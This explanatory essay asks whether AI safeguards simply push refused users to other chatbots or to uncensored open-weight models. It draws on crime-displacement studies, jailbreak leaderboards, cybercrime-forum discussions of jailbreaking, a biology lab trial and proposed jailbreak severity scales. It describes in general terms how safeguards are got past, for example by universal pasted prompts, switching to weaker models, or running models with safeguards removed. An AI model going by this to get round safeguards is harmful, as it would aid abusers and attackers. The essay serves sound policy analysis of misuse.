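Displacement occurs when a blocked offence moves to another place, time, method or target. Guerette and Bowers (2009) describe it as one of the most common criticisms of situational crime prevention, and they set out to count how often it happens. They found 102 evaluations in which researchers had looked for displacement or gathered the data to do so. Many allowed more than one check, such as of nearby streets and of other kinds of crime, so there were 574 observations.

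Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, the opposite happened, and crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the measure didn't cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

A guide for police, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks these results down by type. (Its table adds up to 572 observations, not 574.)

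| How crime might move | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26 per cent is the share of observations that showed some sign of displacement, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime that the measure prevented in only 13 of the studies. In those studies, less crime tended to move than was prevented, so the measures still did some good overall.

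Two reviewers recorded whether each study's result was consistent with displacement, but the studies vary in quality, and many had designs too weak to show whether displacement had occurred. *Appendix A* to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide recommends treating the percentages only as a general indication. Researchers can also miss displacement if offenders move to a place that keeps no data or switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud. A move from one private chatbot to another would be about as hard to detect.

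It also isn't obvious which row of the table a chatbot user belongs in. Someone who switches from one image generator to another still wants a picture of the same mayor, so the target and the offence stay the same. The closest match is probably a change of method, which has only 49 observations.

### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether people move elsewhere depends on whether they are motivated enough to go on, are familiar with the alternatives, and have suitable opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter who finds new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one to steal an occasional item. Career criminals are more likely to look for new targets or learn new skills.

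Diffusion of benefits has a similar explanation. People hear about a new measure without knowing exactly where it applies, so they overestimate the risk or effort in places it doesn't cover. Likewise, if one image generator refuses a user's request, the user might assume that the others would too.

Low motivation should keep most curious users from moving to another chatbot, because they never wanted the picture very much. But the other two factors make moving more likely. A second chatbot has the same text box, so the user can paste in the same request. Criminologists' reassuring results come largely from settings where moving was inconvenient. The shoplifter's distant supermarket might be half an hour away, whereas a second chatbot takes seconds to open.

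Nobody seems to have measured how often people refused by one chatbot try another. A company can't see where its users go next, but researchers could find out by recording volunteers' browsing with their consent. They would have to compare people who were refused with people who made similar requests and were helped, since many people already use more than one chatbot.

### Another chatbot is a click away

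Switching chatbots helps a user only if the next one is easier to get past, and some are much easier than others. In a public contest in November 2026, part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would give a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one success against the most resistant model and about a 45 per cent chance against the least resistant. Casual users would probably do worse than people who enter contests, but the gap between models would matter to them too.

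FAR.AI found a similar divide in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of two leading models held, while those of two others were broken for under $300 each.

These comparisons help businesses choose a model, and there will be more of them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A frustrated user could also use such a ranking to find a model that is less likely to refuse, though someone who only wants a joke picture is unlikely to look one up.

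A short calculation shows how much a safeguard can still achieve when people move. Suppose it stops 1,000 people who would otherwise have made a harmful picture. If a share m of them try another service, and a share q of those succeed there, the number of pictures prevented is

1,000 × (1 − m × q)

If 40 per cent move and 45 per cent of those succeed, the safeguard prevents 820 pictures. Even if everybody moves, it prevents 550 at the same success rate. It prevents none only if everybody moves and succeeds.

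The chance that a user blocked by one service will get the same help from another depends on what other companies do. If one popular service has no safeguards, anyone who finds it will almost certainly get that help, so other companies' safeguards stop only the people who don't bother to look. If every popular service has at least basic safeguards, a user blocked by any of them is less likely to succeed elsewhere. This supports a minimum standard across the industry much more strongly than it supports any one company giving up.

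Displacement can also change the harm. Someone who moved from Grok on X to a private image generator would have had to publish the result separately, under their own name, and some people would not have published it.

### What an uncensored model costs in effort

Open-weight models seem to strengthen the objection, because a user can run one at home with its safeguards removed and no company watching. The best evidence on how people see this option comes from criminals. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 conversations on cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. Forum members liked open models because they had fewer restrictions and kept conversations private when run on their own computers.

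The same people often thought these models weren't good enough. One member told the others to stop recommending them, because a model running on a hobbyist's computer would never offer even 1 per cent of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. That figure wasn't measured, and open models have improved since. Another member offered $120 an hour for help setting up a model that would answer illegal questions. Dupont and colleagues think the weakness of open models explains why forum members put so much effort into jailbreaking ChatGPT and its competitors.

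Open-weight models are a more practical alternative for pictures. The 4chan members whom Medeiros and colleagues studied used them to make images good enough to hurt people. But beginners needed guides, tools and often somebody to answer their questions. The resident who is angry about parking charges gives up after a minute, so he is unlikely to get as far as the first guide.

Setting up a model also differs from jailbreaking one because most of the effort comes at the start. If setup takes three hours, someone who wants one picture spends three hours on it, while someone who wants a hundred spends less than two minutes on each. No company can later repair the model or close the account. So a strict safeguard on a public service is likely to discourage people who want one picture, but push some of those who want many towards a tool that never refuses. The company then loses the chance to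 notice what those heavy users are doing.

People can also use a permissive model without installing anything, because some websites run one for their visitors, much as FlowGPT packaged jailbreaks in 2023. These sites remove most of the technical work, and how many casual users end up on them depends mainly on how easy they are to find, what they charge and whether people trust them.

### What criminals said about AI

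The objection about determined attackers rests on the fact that skilled people still get through. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. If a safeguard can't stop people like that, stopping the woman who wants a joke picture may look like a waste of effort.

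But people who want to commit crimes aren't all skilled. Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects posts from cybercrime forums. Their search returned 12,707 discussions, of which 163 were relevant. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. In about 40 per cent of the conversations, nobody showed any technical knowledge beyond ordinary use of a chatbot. In 32 per cent, contributors seemed able to design and build AI systems of their own, and the rest fell in between.

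The most frequent subject was the misuse of legitimate AI products, which made up 24.4 per cent of the themes that Dupont and colleagues coded. About half of that was about jailbreaking. Most of the rest was about which product worked best for crime, and a little was about getting paid subscriptions through theft or fraud. Some members posted prompts that others could paste in unchanged, and one offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak.

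Doubts made up another 17.6 per cent. Half were about whether AI was useful. Members complained that it wrote unreliable code, and one warned beginners that "good malware still requires advanced technical knowledge". Others complained that machine-written posts were filling up the forums. A smaller group worried about getting caught. They believed OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they told each other not to type confidential details.

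Criminal AI products had a poor reputation too. Forum members mentioned 27 of them, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added. Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 most cybercriminals were still experimenting out of curiosity.

Many of these people therefore resemble the finders and copiers on Reddit, except that they have a criminal purpose. They look for text to paste, give up on tools that disappoint them, and worry about being watched. Because casual users and real criminals are less distinct than the objection implies, a measure aimed at casual copiers, such as quickly patching a public jailbreak, should also hinder these criminals.

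The study is limited because it recorded conversations rather than attacks. The most capable criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, and some contributors were probably undercover analysts. Dupont and colleagues also excluded conversations about making intimate images, partly because these came mainly from low-level forums, so the study has no evidence on the kind of abuse casual users are most likely to commit.

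The conversations are also more than a year old. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A forum member with access to that kind of help would have much less reason to complain about unreliable code.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could make an ordinary person dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without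 safety classifiers, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get past those.

The participants worked through five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no benefit and a substantial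 one.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Anthropic's small planning trial had a more worrying result, since people with an unprotected model did significantly better than people with only the internet. The two results can both be right, because Anthropic scored plans while Hong and colleagues scored lab work, which takes manual skill that a good plan doesn't provide. In the lab study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

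The trial is fairly reassuring about casual users. A curious person who got past a biology safeguard in mid-2025 would still have faced weeks of difficult practical work, and almost everyone who tried similar work under good conditions failed to finish it. Anyone who would persist that long is by definition determined. This supports Anthropic's decision to build its weapons safeguards around sustained effort rather than single questions.

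The trial's result may not hold for later models. The strongest models it tested date from the summer of 2025, and two of those became available only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models are improving, people are getting better at using them, and developers are building tools that automate laboratory work. Better training might also have helped participants get more out of the same models, since two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. On the other hand, the trial supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

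### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

If some jailbreaks are trivial and others dangerous, companies and governments need a way to tell them apart. Two proposals for doing this appeared within a few days of each other in the summer of 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5.

Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores to set a minimum Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic can raise the level afterwards, for instance if a repair will take a long time or if the jailbreak has already exposed a serious flaw in widely used software, but it can't lower it.

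Ben Hayum, a research assistant at CNAS, proposed an alternative for the US government that would cover any subject, including weapons. He also uses four measures but doesn't turn them into a number.

| What is being judged | Anthropic's measure | Hayum's measure |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked ability is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
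| How much skill and effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Diffusion, in part |
| How easily people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works over a long conversation or task | No separate measure | Depth |

Anthropic's measure of capability gain focuses on what an expert would want. It compares the jailbroken model with the tools an attacker already has, and jailbreaks score highest if they produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. An experienced hacker gains nothing from a model that explains a textbook attack, though the explanation might interest a beginner.

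The other measures cover ordinary people. Discoverability is highest when a jailbreak is already public, and lowest when finding it takes months of specialist work or when a trusted person has reported it in confidence. Ease of weaponization measures how little AI skill someone who already has the method needs to produce a working attack. A jailbreak that works when pasted once scores high on ease of weaponization, but it scores high on discoverability only if people can easily get it. Hayum's diffusion is similar, ranging from a single sophisticated team, to groups that share methods, to a technique and finally a complete prompt that anyone can read.

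Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the gain would have been large. Finding the same flaw today provides no gain because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

### An easy trick and a hard one

Two invented jailbreaks show how the measures work together. The easy one is a single sentence, popular on Reddit, that makes a chatbot demonstrate a well-known attack from a beginners' course. Anyone can find and use it, so it gets the top score for discoverability and ease of weaponization. But the course is free, so the capability gain is zero, and under Anthropic's rule that ends the scoring at CJS-0. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic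 gave the same rating to a similar example of its own, a harmless database attack taken from common tutorials. Hayum would rate the Reddit jailbreak high on diffusion and low on what it unlocks.

A specialist team took four months to find the hard jailbreak. It lets a model discover serious, unknown flaws in many kinds of software, but each result takes days of skilled prompting, and the team has told only the developer. The jailbreak would score very high on capability gain and breadth, low on ease of weaponization, and zero on discoverability. Its total would be well below the maximum, so its provisional level would probably be below CJS-4. The developer might still raise that level because of the flaws the model could find.

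Suppose someone turns the hard jailbreak into one paragraph that works every time and posts it on Reddit. It gives an expert the same help as before, but its ratings for ease of weaponization and discoverability both rise to the top of the scale. It now closely resembles Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, which Mitchell describes as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. On this scale, then, a jailbreak is most severe when it offers something experts want and ordinary people can use.

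Like Anthropic's scale, Hayum's doesn't count how many people are using a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a similar gap in CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, which measures how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Security teams later gained a second score, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks might estimate how many people will paste one in the next month. That would give a company some reason to act on a popular jailbreak even when the jailbreak offers experts nothing.

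Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live computer systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's four measures don't include which systems the model can access. That access matters a good deal for casual misuse, because the companies that add AI to their products decide how much damage a bored user could do.

### When numbers matter and when one success is enough

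*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks into four factors, which also work for other kinds of misuse. In simplified form,

expected harm = N × a × p × H

where N is the number of attackers, a is how often each one tries, p is the chance that a try succeeds, and H is the harm from each success.

The number of abusive images of real people depends heavily on how many people try to make them. If 100,000 people each try twice and half of the attempts work, they make 100,000 images. A safeguard that deters half of these people prevents 50,000 images, even if the rest carry on as before. Each image can hurt the person in it, so preventing some is worthwhile even if determined abusers still make others.

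The Grok data partly support stopping casual users even if others get through. One-time users accounted for 44 per cent of the cases that Fontana and colleagues found and repeat users for the rest, so a company dealing with this kind of harm needs measures for both.

The reasoning is different for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because a single success would be a disaster. Suppose ten determined attackers each have a 5 per cent chance of success, and 100,000 casual users each have a one-in-a-million chance. If they act independently, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 46 per cent.

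- Stopping every casual user lowers it to 40 per cent.
- Halving each determined attacker's chance lowers it to 30 per cent.

These numbers are invented and far too high for any real weapon, but they show why a company worried about such a harm should direct most of its effort at the ten. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the casual users' chance may be even smaller relative to theirs, since somebody who loses interest after five minutes won't complete weeks of laboratory work.

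The picture of the mayor falls between these two kinds of harm. A hundred joke versions in group chats may do little damage, while one convincing version, posted by the campaign worker the night before the vote, could affect the result. Stopping the jokes wouldn't prevent that. But if the angry resident's neighbours see a new fake every week, the damage grows with the number of fakes, because people may start to believe them or stop believing real photographs.

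Casual users can also raise the risk of the gravest harms, without attempting them, by publishing jailbreaks. In the example with ten determined attackers, suppose that a hobbyist who may only want to solve a puzzle posts a universal jailbreak, and it doubles each attacker's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40 to 65 per cent, a much larger increase than casual users could cause by attempting the harm themselves. Anthropic calls highly effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning techniques for its weapons safeguards. A bounty for reporting the jailbreak before posting it, or a quick fix, would keep it from helping attackers who rely on copying, but would not stop an attacker who can find one alone.
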